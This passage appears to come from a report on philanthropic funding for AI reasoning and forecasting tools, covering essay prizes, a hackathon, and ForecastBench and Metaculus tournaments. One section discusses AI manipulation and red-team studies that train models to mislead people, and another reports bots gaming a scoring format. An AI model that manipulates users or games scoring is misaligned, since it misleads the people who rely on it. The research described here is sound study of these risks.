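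The argument also depends on people having time to adopt the tools. If AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence, there may be almost no period in which good forecasting software could help. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) responds that existing systems already seem close to what important new tools would need, that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. It aims to encourage a path on which AI improves how people find information and make decisions before it does anything more dramatic. However, it expresses more confidence that the order of events matters than in any prediction of what that order will be.

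### Habits and standards

Finnveden gave several reasons to start early even if better tools will come later. An institution needs time to earn a reputation, and one that fills a gap first may keep its advantage. Bad reasoning can also sustain itself, since people who reason badly are poor judges of which methods would help them.

The most interesting reason is that opposing sides of a controversial subject may agree to trust an AI system before it has given its view, while each can still hope that it will agree with them. Two political parties might, for example, agree to rely on a tool's estimates of what tax cuts cost. Once the tool has contradicted one party, that party has a motive to call it unreliable. Finnveden thought the period before this happens was a chance to get people on record as trusting a method.

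The August essay proposes several standards for this period. Developers would publish how their models decide what to tell people, and independent evaluators would report on how truthful the models are. The law might forbid anyone from paying to have a model speak well of them. Finnveden warned that a law against AI falsehoods could itself be used as a political weapon.

Finnveden called this part of the case less solid than the argument that good reasoning matters, and the history of judgmental forecasting is a reason for caution. Forecasters have long had useful practices, such as keeping score of their predictions, but most professions have not adopted them. Writing for Forethought, Finnveden guessed that this was because professional cultures change slowly and the practices did not help outsiders enough to beat experienced professionals. Finnveden expected AI forecasting to spread more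 easily, because people already score AI systems and the systems would eventually be much better than human experts. If so, adoption would depend mostly on how good the tools became, and less on who started early.

### What six months might be worth

Suppose a grant pays for a tool that checks the evidence behind official decisions about AI, and officials can start using it today. Without the grant, a company would release an equivalent in six months. A year from now, general AI models will do the job just as well.

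| Period | With the grant | Without the grant | Gain from the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 | Specialised tool | No tool | Six months of use |
| Months 7 to 12 | Specialised tool | Equivalent tool from a company | None |
| After month 12 | General models | General models | None |

The tool is useful for a year, but only six months of that counts as the grant's effect. If officials make two important decisions a month and use the tool for a quarter of them, they use it for three decisions in those six months. If it cuts the chance of a serious mistake from 10% to 8% each time, the grant prevents an average of 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 mistakes. At a cost of $300,000, that is $5 million per mistake prevented, which would be very good value if the mistake were a catastrophe but terrible value if it were a badly drafted form.

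The gain shrinks if general models improve faster. If they caught up after three months, the grant would prevent only 0.03 mistakes, at a cost of $10 million per mistake prevented. Slow adoption can also shrink the gain. Suppose officials already use general models but need eight months to start using any new tool. The funded tool would then be used for four months before general models replaced it, and the company's tool would never be used, so the gain would be four months.

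In these figures, the decisions are spread evenly over time, but a few may matter far more than others. If the most important decision comes in month 3, officials have the tool only because of the grant, whereas by month 9 they would have had one anyway. Forethought's case for short speed-ups relies on some months mattering more than others, but a funder cannot reliably know in advance which months those will be. The calculation also leaves out any lasting effect on habits or standards, which could make the grant much more valuable.

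### Companies may build the tools anyway

The example assumes that a company would have taken six months to build the tool, but for many tools the delay might be close to zero. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) acknowledge that companies may already have taken the best opportunities, and that a charity that gets in first may only displace work a company would have done. They also note that better AI may later make the same work trivially easy, or make it irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

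They replied that these effects take time and are stronger in some places than others. A market might take a year or two to adjust, and a speed-up in the meantime could still come at a crucial moment. Funders could also pick work that companies have little reason to do, or that AI will be slow to automate, such as studies with human participants. They could favour good datasets, which outlast any one model, over software built around a particular model's weaknesses.

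Finnveden had given similar advice in 2024. It drew on what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that methods that use growing computing power tend to overtake those that rely on human knowledge built in by hand. Finnveden therefore favoured projects that would benefit from more computing power, such as having AI write large numbers of forecasting questions and later look up the answers. Finnveden also suggested finding reliable ways to date old documents, so that researchers could train a model only on the past and test it on what happened next. Dating documents is difficult because a web page with an old date may contain later edits that reveal the answer.

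Finnveden also saw value in tools that would soon be obsolete, since an impressive demonstration might persuade AI companies and governments to invest earlier. But it was unclear whether a good forecasting demo would change anyone's mind, or whether people would rely on their general impression of the latest model's intelligence. Finnveden wanted AI companies to start their own reasoning projects, because they would have the best models first and their decisions would matter a great deal.

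With these replies, part of the case still holds. They are a stronger argument for funding tests, data and experiments than for funding another app built on a current model, which is what most small grants and hackathons produce. Market neglect also doesn't always justify a grant. Companies may neglect a tool because its benefits go to society as a whole, in which case a grant makes sense. But they may also neglect it because few people want to use it, and a grant would then fund a product that goes unused.

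Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also considered whether such work might speed up AI in general, a worry that later influenced the design of Coefficient Giving's call.

### The same skills serve manipulation

An AI system that can predict which arguments change people's minds can use those arguments to lead people towards the truth or away from it. Finnveden put superhuman persuasion first among the ways AI could make people's beliefs worse. A widely used model could learn from far more conversations than any human ever has. People's beliefs might then depend less on evidence and more on what the model's owners wanted them to think.

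AI filters that protect people from persuasion could, if strict enough, also keep them from ever hearing an argument that would have changed their minds. People may ask their AI assistants to filter out views they find repugnant, and some of those views may be correct. A community could also press its members to use such filters.

Finnveden's answer was to widen the gap between how well AI persuades people of true things and how well it persuades them of anything at all. One test Finnveden cited had found the models of the time significantly better at persuading people of true statements than of false ones. To keep it that way, researchers could train a model to manipulate volunteers, study its tactics and train other systems to spot them. They could also ask a team to make an AI forecaster as subtly misleading as possible, then see whether the people taking its advice noticed. Evaluators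 could quiz people on a subject before and after they talked to a model about it. Lower scores afterwards might mean the model was misleading them.

This is a good research programme, but, as Finnveden pointed out in the August essay, it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. An advertiser can count sales the same day, while a charity that wants people to hold accurate beliefs about AI risk may wait years to find out what was accurate. Without intervention, persuasion will probably improve faster than methods for helping people form accurate beliefs, so the objection is strong against tools that simply try to convince people. It is weaker against tools that show their sources and let the user check each step.

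Coordination tools have a similar weakness. Forethought acknowledged that they could help a small clique gain power over everyone else, and that tools for making binding commitments could help someone issue credible threats. By December 2025 its researchers were warning that AI built into social platforms could "manipulate or mislead" if people were careless.

People may distrust even an honest model. On Forethought's newsletter, one reader of the 2026 sketches asked whether people would believe that the underlying models had no subtle bias. The reply was that developers would partly find out as they went along and could adjust the models or their instructions, though the problem might hold back some applications. It also recommended independent tests for bias, flattery and manipulation. The reader still worried that half the public would see a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other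 half as right-wing.

A model that might be dangerous is also a questionable source of advice about how dangerous it is. Finnveden accepted this but thought people might have good reason to trust models at one level of ability while still worrying about more capable ones.

### The 2024 essay prize

The first of the small programmes to grow out of these ideas was a $25,000 essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, announced it in 2024, with entries due by 14 July. They used "wisdom" to mean thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. A plan made of clever steps can still be unwise if the planner loses sight of the original goal. "Philosophy" meant using thought to look for answers that nobody can observe.

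The organisers feared that AI would learn to act cleverly before it learned to act wisely. They said the whole area needed exploring and had no particular disaster in mind. Judges were to look for an important question, good analysis or new ideas, clear writing, and something others could build on.

The competition drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The organisers had planned a first prize of $10,000 and a second of $5,000, but the judges agreed more about which four entries were best than about their order. The organisers therefore split $20,000 among those four and gave ten runners-up $500 each.

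| Prize | Winner | Main idea | A judge's reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | Rudolf Laine | Much of wisdom comes from stored experience, such as culture and habit, instead of fresh calculation | Inherited habits can be harmful, and wisdom includes knowing when to drop them |
| $6,000 | Thane Ruthenis | Definitions of wisdom and philosophy that might be precise enough to automate | Many claims lacked supporting arguments |
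| $4,000 | Chris Leong | A comparison of four ways to produce wise AI, and the idea of a "wisdom explosion" | The case for imitating wise people was unconvincing |
| $3,000 | Gabriel Recchia | Datasets that teach models to spot errors and misleading statements | The proposal was sensible but not very original |

One runner-up, Oscar Delaney, argued against the premise of the competition. Delaney understood wisdom as a kind of intuition that is easy to state but hard to justify. Since people need to be able to check the reasoning of early advanced AI, Delaney argued, they should prefer AI that reasons carefully to AI that offers wise sayings. The philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, came to a similar view after reading the entries. Manley was more optimistic about AI that supports human reasoning than about AI that is itself wise, at least as a way to solve AI safety.

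One judge, Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought and by then chief executive of Elicit, wanted essays that improved the relevant concepts, reasoned soundly, and connected to experiments or working systems. He thought the winning essays had about one to one and a half of these features on average. Another judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, worried that highly conceptual work was a long way from any practical effect.

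Some entrants had nevertheless built things. Maximilian Noichl used automated tools to map part of the literature on the philosophy of AI, and Paal Kvarberg had tested prototypes of a system for showing how evidence supports a conclusion. Leong planned to run a project based on the winning essays at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer programme for safety research. The final version of Recchia's essay linked to a project to build datasets. The competition's ideas were a reasonable return on $25,000, although 76 of the 90 entries won no money and the competition did not test whether any of the proposals made people or machines wiser.

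### The March 2025 hackathon

The next programme was a one-day hackathon that funded prototypes. Stuhlmüller had approached Austin Chen of Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable funding, about doing more for the field. They discussed a grants programme and a fellowship, but Chen persuaded Stuhlmüller to start with a hackathon. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* reports that about 40 people took part. They worked for eight hours and presented nine projects to the judges, who split $10,000 among three winners.

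Campbell Hutcheson won with Symphronesis, which searches the comments under a post on the discussion site LessWrong for objections and highlights the passages they dispute. Readers can then jump from a claim to the objection. Chen liked the design, but an audience member pointed out that LessWrong already had better tools of this kind than any other site.

Panda Smith and Charlie George built a program that looks for errors serious enough to justify retracting a scientific paper. It considers only the paper's reasoning and ignores outside clues to its quality. The pair ran it on 100 papers, which Chen praised because demonstrations of AI tools often rely on one or two favourable examples. But one early user gave it a recent paper and got a 90% retraction score, even though the program found nothing wrong with most of the paper. After that user's second paper, every attempt produced an error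 message.

David Nachman's Squaretable helps a user choose between options. A language model suggests what to consider, how much weight to give each factor and how well each option does on it. The tool then calculates the scores with ordinary arithmetic, and the whole table stays on screen so the user can change any number. Nachman did not think the model's suggestions were especially good, but the design makes bad ones easy to find.

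Another entry, by Evan Hadfield, was a consensus tool in which language models act as extra participants, proposing statements and voting on them. OpenAI's grant teams had instead used models to summarise what real people thought. Hadfield's tool had no working live demo on the day. Another project screened proposals on Manifund's site. Stuhlmüller said he needed such a tool, but its scores did not impress Chen.

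Stuhlmüller opened the event by asking how anyone could tell whether a tool "genuinely improves people's thinking" or was merely fun to use. Eight hours was too short to find out. The judges relied on demonstrations and brief questions, which the organisers admitted favoured flashy presentations over useful products. The organisers had hoped for 15 to 20 projects, and they saw no clear route from the prototypes to real use. The code for Symphronesis and the paper checker is public, as are recordings of all the demonstrations.

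The organisers also regretted that they had not found more people from outside their existing networks, and that two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit, which co-hosted the event. The field was small. Stuhlmüller had judged the essay prize that Cotton-Barratt ran in 2024. Stuhlmüller and Finnveden both commented on drafts of the Forethought paper and came to the hackathon. Cotton-Barratt had helped write the hackathon's list of project ideas. Such a group can organise an event quickly, but its members are likely to share blind spots about what other people would use.

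The two programmes paid out $35,000 in total. Larger sums followed from funders including the Future of Life Foundation, which had already supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the Forethought paper and ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning later in 2025.

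## 2024 to 2026: forecasting grants and the AI benchmarks they paid for

Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants were hundreds of times larger than the essay prize and the hackathon. Most of the money went to two organisations it already supported, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and the forecasting website Metaculus. Each built a public test comparing AI forecasts with those of skilled people.

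### The portfolio

Coefficient Giving's forecasting programme, which closed as a separate fund in March 2026, began as a response to vague predictions. The funder pointed out that people in finance and sport estimate odds and later check them, while major decisions in national security or public health often depend on intuition. An adviser who says something will "probably" happen may mean 60% or 90%, so nobody can tell afterwards how good the judgement was. The programme supported forecasting platforms and tools (including AI tools), research on methods, tournaments, and projects promoting forecasting for high-stakes decisions.

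FRI received the most funding. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* records two grants in February 2025 worth $10,080,000 over three years. They funded research on forecasting and work to make it more relevant to policy, including estimates of existential risks and a search for early warning signs. An earlier $6.3 million from Open Philanthropy paid for work including a new forecasting platform and tests of different techniques. Open Philanthropy also gave FRI $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of experts who forecast AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects. Open Philanthropy lists smaller awards too, including a $75,000 prize for FRI's write-up of a 2022 tournament on existential risk, $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagree about AI, and $60,000 to analyse data from large competitions.

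Metaculus received $2,750,000 for its platform in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus*. Open Philanthropy expected the money to improve forecasts about AI and biosecurity, and so help people working on those subjects make better decisions. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Hypermind $121,124 to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development. Longterm Wiki's *Sage* (2026), an entry in a copy of the grants database, lists a $7,275 contract in November 2024 with Sage, which publishes the newsletter *AI Digest*, for questions about AI progress in 2025.

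Open Philanthropy paid for AI benchmarks from a different budget. It had requested proposals for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, and it filed the resulting grants under risks from advanced AI. These included $532,400 to Metaculus for tournaments between language models and humans, and $100,000 to FRI to develop a benchmark with the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

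These two grants total $632,400, about 2% of the roughly $26.6 million in grants to FRI and Metaculus described here and in the account of funding before 2023. General support may have covered some of the benchmarks' other costs. Even so, the best public evidence on AI forecasting cost little compared with the rest of the portfolio.

### Scoring a forecast

For *n* yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is

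Brier score = [(*f*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*f*₂ − *o*₂)² + … + (*f*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²] / *n*

where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose Priya and Jonas answer the same three questions.

| Question | Outcome | Priya's forecast | Priya's score | Jonas's forecast | Jonas's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut interest rates this month? | Yes | 70% | 0.0900 | 95% | 0.0025 |
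| Will the rail strike end by Friday? | No | 30% | 0.0900 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Will the governor win re-election? | Yes | 60% | 0.1600 | 10% | 0.8100 |
| Average | | | 0.113 | | 0.272 |

Jonas was closer on two of the three questions but has the worse score, because squaring the errors penalises one confident mistake heavily. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten him.

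The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If Priya believes a rate cut is 70% likely and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 95%, it rises to about 0.27. Her expected score is lowest when she reports 70%, the probability she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the Brier score for this reason.

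Brier scores are hard to compare when people have answered different questions. A forecaster asked only about near-certainties will score very well without being especially skilled. Metaculus avoids part of this problem by comparing forecasters on the same question. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of one forecaster's probability for the actual outcome to the other's, so zero means they are level. Against Priya, Jonas would score +30.5 on each of the first two questions and −179.2 on the third, an average of −39.4.

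### ForecastBench

Researchers had previously tested models mostly on questions about past events too recent to be in the models' training data. Karger and colleagues saw three weaknesses in this method: the answers soon enter newer models' training data, nobody outside the company that built a model can be sure when its training data ends, and developers have a financial motive to tune their systems to a fixed test.

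ForecastBench, run by FRI, uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A program collects them every night from nine sources. Four are forecasting sites: Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket, where traders' bets imply a probability. The other five are databases, such as Yahoo Finance and ACLED, which tracks conflicts and protests around the world. For these, the program writes questions from a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. When Karger and colleagues described the system, it held 2,060 questions from forecasting sites and 4,375 from databases. A small language model sorted them by subject and discarded poor ones.

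Every two weeks, FRI sends 1,000 of these questions to AI teams. Half are pairs, for which a model must give the probability of each of the four combinations of outcomes. A good forecaster should consider whether the two outcomes are related. For example, a record high for the stock market has a lot to do with whether there is a recession, but probably nothing to do with whether Spain wins the World Cup. Database questions also ask for forecasts at eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, so one pair can require 32 probabilities.

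The teams have 24 hours to answer, too little time for a person to do 1,000 questions by hand. They must answer every question, so that no team can improve its score by skipping hard ones. FRI fills in any blanks, entering 50% for database questions and the human crowd's current forecast for market questions. Karger and colleagues accepted that entering the crowd's forecast might look generous, but they did not want to reward teams for copying numbers from the market sites.

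A market question may take months to resolve. Until then, ForecastBench scores each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. This produces results sooner, and crowds tend to become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. But a model that is more accurate than the crowd will temporarily score worse than it should.

For the human comparison, FRI gave 200 of the questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, and used each group's median forecast. It left out the pairs because superforecasters' time is expensive. FRI had the questions ready ten days before the deadline to give both groups time to answer.

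In the first round, in 2024, the researchers tested 17 language models. The best, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as the median member of the public. Superforecasters did better, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 times. The models were behind even when the researchers gave them news articles and, for market questions, the crowd's forecast.

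By October 2025 the gap between AI models and superforecasters had narrowed. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample, and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

### The 2026 leaderboard

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, ranked first, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before giving a final probability.

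On market questions, Cassi was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median. FRI considered this significant because market questions often concern one-off events that require judgement, while database questions favour a machine that can look up many figures. On database questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which lists systems before they have been in the test long enough to appear on the main one.

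"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one FRI observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. For xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Neither figure rules out equality, but the lower one gives more reason to suspect a real difference.

The comparison also relies on superforecasters' predictions from 2024, when FRI last collected them. The 2026 systems answered different questions, so FRI has to estimate how the superforecasters and the systems would compare on the same ones. It acknowledged that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

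Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that its forecasters had worked largely alone in the 2024 exercise and had barely updated their answers. Discussion and updating are central to how they normally work, and the company cited randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. It also thought many of the market questions were really database questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

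Good Judgment's most persuasive objection was that a system can score well by copying market prices. An earlier FRI analysis had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost perfectly correlated (0.994) with the market prices it was shown. When a system leaves a question blank, FRI's own rule fills in the crowd's forecast. A high rank on market questions therefore doesn't by itself show that a system adds anything to the market price, which anyone can look up for free. The objection has little force against the database results, because those questions come with no price to copy.

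Good Judgment also described a *Financial Times* comparison on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did only about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, the market-implied probability was in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast had at times been below 90%. This is consistent with the charge of copying, but the comparison covers only one kind of decision, on which superforecasters already had a strong record, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result.

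A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results raised the opposite objection, that it was unfair to compare one model with the median of a whole group, since a median is usually more accurate than most of the group's members. Teams have since addressed much of this problem by combining several models, as Cassi does.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another AI forecasting system, criticised both ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments for including questions of little practical importance, such as those about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Such questions can still measure skill, but a funder who wants better decisions about pandemics learns less from them.

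### The Metaculus tournaments

On 8 July 2024, Metaculus began its tournaments for bots that use AI to make forecasts automatically. It had announced plans for four quarterly contests, each with $30,000 in prizes. Five to ten yes-or-no questions would open every day and close after 24 hours, and only a bot's forecast at closing time would count. Entrants could not see the forecasts of Metaculus's human users.

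Open Philanthropy's $532,400 grant supported the series, and Metaculus reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had donated credits so that entrants could use their models. Prizes in the first four contests came to less than a quarter of the grant, leaving most of it for other costs. In February 2026 Metaculus brought its AI forecasting work together under the name FutureEval. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), its bot tournaments offer $175,000 in prizes a year.

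The format has become harder. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed for $50,000 in prizes by answering 297 scored questions. Besides yes-or-no questions, they faced multiple-choice questions and questions that asked for a number, such as the average US petrol price in April. A new question opened every two hours and stayed open for 90 minutes.

Ten Pros, professional forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their record on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts, but the bots could see none of this. The Pros' conditions were therefore closer to those Good Judgment wanted. Metaculus compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on questions the Pros had not answered, so that a bot could not be selected because of luck on the comparison questions.

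| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not statistically different from zero |

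For yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. An average of −0.26 means they gave it about 0.3% less.

The bots scored lower in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, although the confidence intervals are wide enough that their real standing may not have changed. Most of the gap between the two teams then disappeared within a year. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that if the teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would occur about 93% of the time. The small improvement from spring to summer could also easily be chance.

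This is better evidence of near-parity than the ForecastBench result, because people and machines answered the same questions at the same time. But Metaculus warned against calling the spring result a tie, since 99 questions are too few to show that two teams are equal. The Pros scored better on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, much as Priya's one win outweighed both of Jonas's.

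In spring, bots did best on numerical questions, scoring +3.47 against the Pros, compared with −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple choice. These samples are small. Metaculus's software also rejected some of the worst numerical forecasts, so the bots that made them escaped the penalty. Some bots put all their probability on whole numbers when the answer could not be a fraction, which a human using the website could not easily do. This raised a bot's score without improving its forecast, so Metaculus changed the format of affected questions when it noticed.

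Individual Pros were still ahead of individual bots, but by a smaller margin than before. In spring, Pros would have taken nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking. In summer, Wilson reported, they had six of the top ten, including the first four. Near-parity also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, so someone who picks a forecasting bot at random should expect much worse advice than a Pro would give.

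### The Metaculus Cup

The bot tournaments use humans as a benchmark, while the Metaculus Cup lets people and bots enter the same competition. The Cup has a new batch of topical questions each week, and Metaculus lists $5,000 in prizes for the autumn 2026 season. In spring 2026, humans came first and second and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

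AI systems rose further in the rankings during the summer season. On 20 August a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who had begun working with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but now thought they were close. The season ended in September with AI systems in the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). This was the first time an AI had won the Cup.

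Astral Codex Ten noted that a season has only about 50 questions and that luck plays a large part in any forecasting competition. With many entrants, the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled. The Cup result is therefore weak evidence that the best bots are better than the best people. But it agrees with the results of the two larger tests, and it came from a contest that humans were trying to win.

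### Better models and better systems

The grants paid for the tests, while AI companies paid for the general models, and businesses and hobbyists built most of the forecasting systems around those models. In spring 2026, hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots. The general models would have improved without the grants, so any credit the funders can claim for better AI forecasts depends partly on how much the forecasting systems contributed.

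Metaculus's own bots help to separate the effect of the language model from that of the system built around it. Each bot runs a different model with the same instructions, which are about 30 lines long and have changed little since 2024. They include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Each bot searches for news, asks its model for five forecasts and combines them. If such a bot does nearly as well as the most elaborate entrants, their extra complexity is not adding much.

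| Tournament | Rank of the best simple bot | Model |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 4th | GPT-4o |
| October to December 2024 | 6th | o1-preview |
| January to March 2025 | 1st | o1 |
| April to June 2025 | 2nd of 96 | o3 |
| Autumn 2025 | 14th of 134 | Not stated |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 | GPT-5.1 |

Until mid-2025, a simple bot could compete with any other bot, but only if it used a new model. Wilson and Bash recorded that the GPT-4o bot fell from 4th place to 17th and then to 44th, second from last, as its rivals moved to newer models. Metaculus concluded from the April to June 2025 tournament that models mattered more than prompts.

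Since then the simple bots have fallen behind, which Metaculus attributes to better scaffolding, the software that directs a model's searches and combines its answers. The winner of the spring 2026 tournament, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research at once and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle a question. After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus had similarly concluded from a survey that differences in scaffolding matter much more once everyone uses a leading model.

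But the falling ranks probably exaggerate the contribution of scaffolding. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged throughout the spring season, while other entrants could switch to newer models. Among the ten best entrants who answered Metaculus's spring survey, nine used GPT-5.4 for at least part of their final forecast. The best simple bot used GPT-5.1, so some of its disadvantage may have come from its older model. The number of entrants also grew, so 18th place in 2026 was a better result than it would have been in a field of 96.

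Other results from the spring also suggest that a bot's performance depends on its model. Metaculus tested eight models with and without extra reasoning before answering, and all eight did better with it. The extra reasoning raised GPT-5.1's average score from 4.56 to 11.32, where zero is the average of the competing bots. Of all the design choices in the survey, using GPT-5.4 correlated most strongly with a bot's score, at 0.42. However, none of the correlations was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for having tested 33 choices.

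There is less agreement about search. *AIA Forecaster* argues that effective search may be the most important part of a forecasting system, and several bot makers told Metaculus that research quality was what held them back. Yet when Metaculus ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven different research set-ups, the best two were almost level and most of the differences could have been due to chance. These findings are compatible if performance depends on how a system decides what to look for and checks what it finds, and very little on which search company it uses.

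Combining forecasts also helped a little. Against the Pros in spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But the bot team improved by 19 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and the 2025 team had also combined ten bots. Most of the gain must therefore have come from better models, better scaffolding, or newer models that make better use of scaffolding. Metaculus has noticed newer models making clearly better use of scaffolding since autumn 2025.

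Measuring how much models and scaffolding each contributed would require running the best 2026 scaffolding with a 2025 model, and 2025 scaffolding with a 2026 model, on the same new questions. Nobody has published that experiment. On the present evidence, general models explain most of the progress up to mid-2025, and both models and scaffolding have contributed since. Funders helped improve scaffolding indirectly, through tournaments that gave builders a reason to compete, quick feedback, and a public record of what worked. That record included the code of some of the best bots, such as the one that placed 11th in spring 2026, which anyone could copy for free.

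Companies such as Cassi and Preseen also have commercial reasons to build forecasting systems, and they might have made similar progress without the tournaments. They have less reason to pay for a neutral test that could show their product is less accurate than ten human forecasters. The grants probably did more to inform the public about AI forecasting than to improve it. A separate dispute, over whether more accurate forecasts lead to better decisions, reached a critical point at Coefficient Giving in 2026.

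## 2025: the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship

The physicist Anthony Aguirre started the forecasting site Metaculus to help people plan for the future, but found that its forecasts seldom changed what anyone did. He also runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on the risks of advanced AI. He told the podcast AXRP that Metaculus had been of "surprisingly little" use to FLI, because hardly any decision depends on whether an event is 70% or 80% likely (Filan, 2025).

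There were exceptions. Aguirre believed that some people had left Ukraine because forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of war higher than most observers did, and that AI safety researchers plan differently depending on whether its forecasters expect human-level AI in 2030 or 2035. But he thought most of the value came before anyone made a forecast, when people worked out what they had to decide, what they needed to know, and how to turn that into a precise question.

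This is one person's impression, though Aguirre had more reason than most to report the opposite. If it is right, people with access to excellent forecasts may still need help deciding what to ask and what to do. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which Aguirre also leads, paid 30 fellows to work on AI tools for reasoning and coordination.

### A well-funded incubator

FLF is FLI's sister organisation and starts new organisations. Aguirre told Filan that it provides seed money, finds leaders, helps design what each organisation will do and supports its early operations. By February 2025 FLF had fully launched one, a technical AI policy group called CARMA. It had also taken over Wise Ancestors, a former FLI project that tries to prevent the extinction of other species and to store their genetic data. FLF had recently grown from one employee to two.

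The foundation had a large budget relative to its staff. Longterm Wiki's *Future Of Life Foundation*, which draws on the foundation's tax filings, records about $25.0 million from FLI in 2022, $15.7 million in 2023 and $18.1 million in 2024, a total of $58.8 million. FLF spent none of it in the first year. The two organisations also share leaders. Aguirre is FLF's president, and Jaan Tallinn, the investor who had earlier funded Ought, is a director of both.

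FLI's largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, according to FLI's *Finances*. Part of Buterin's 2021 gift serves as an endowment, so FLI is less exposed to a sudden loss of funding than the Future Fund was. FLI also refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. FLF's fellows could therefore build a tool that embarrassed an AI company without putting FLI's funding at risk, whereas OpenAI's grant teams had been working for the company whose rules their projects were about.

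In early 2025 FLF had not published a list of the organisations it wanted to create, and Aguirre encouraged possible founders to get in touch. For the fellowship, FLF advertised a subject and let the fellows look for ideas.

### Twelve weeks

Oliver Sourbut of FLF posted the call on LessWrong on 19 May 2025. Applicants had until 9 June, and the fellowship ran from 14 July to 3 October. Each fellow would receive a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 of computing power and the use of a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. FLF's job posting, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, described a full-time, hybrid contract open to people anywhere in the world, including professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers.

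The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, defined the field by what might go wrong. Fast changes and high stakes could disorient leaders, lead them to misunderstand their situation or stop them from agreeing on what to do. FLF wanted tools to help with each problem. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| What might go wrong | What a tool should help people do | Example |
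|---|---|---|
| Leaders lose track of events | Follow the state of play | A regulator sees which of an AI company's safety promises are missing from its latest report |
| They misunderstand the situation | Make decisions they can stand behind | A minister sees which assumption a planned export rule depends on |
| They fail to coordinate | Act in step with others | Two companies find terms on which both would delay a release |

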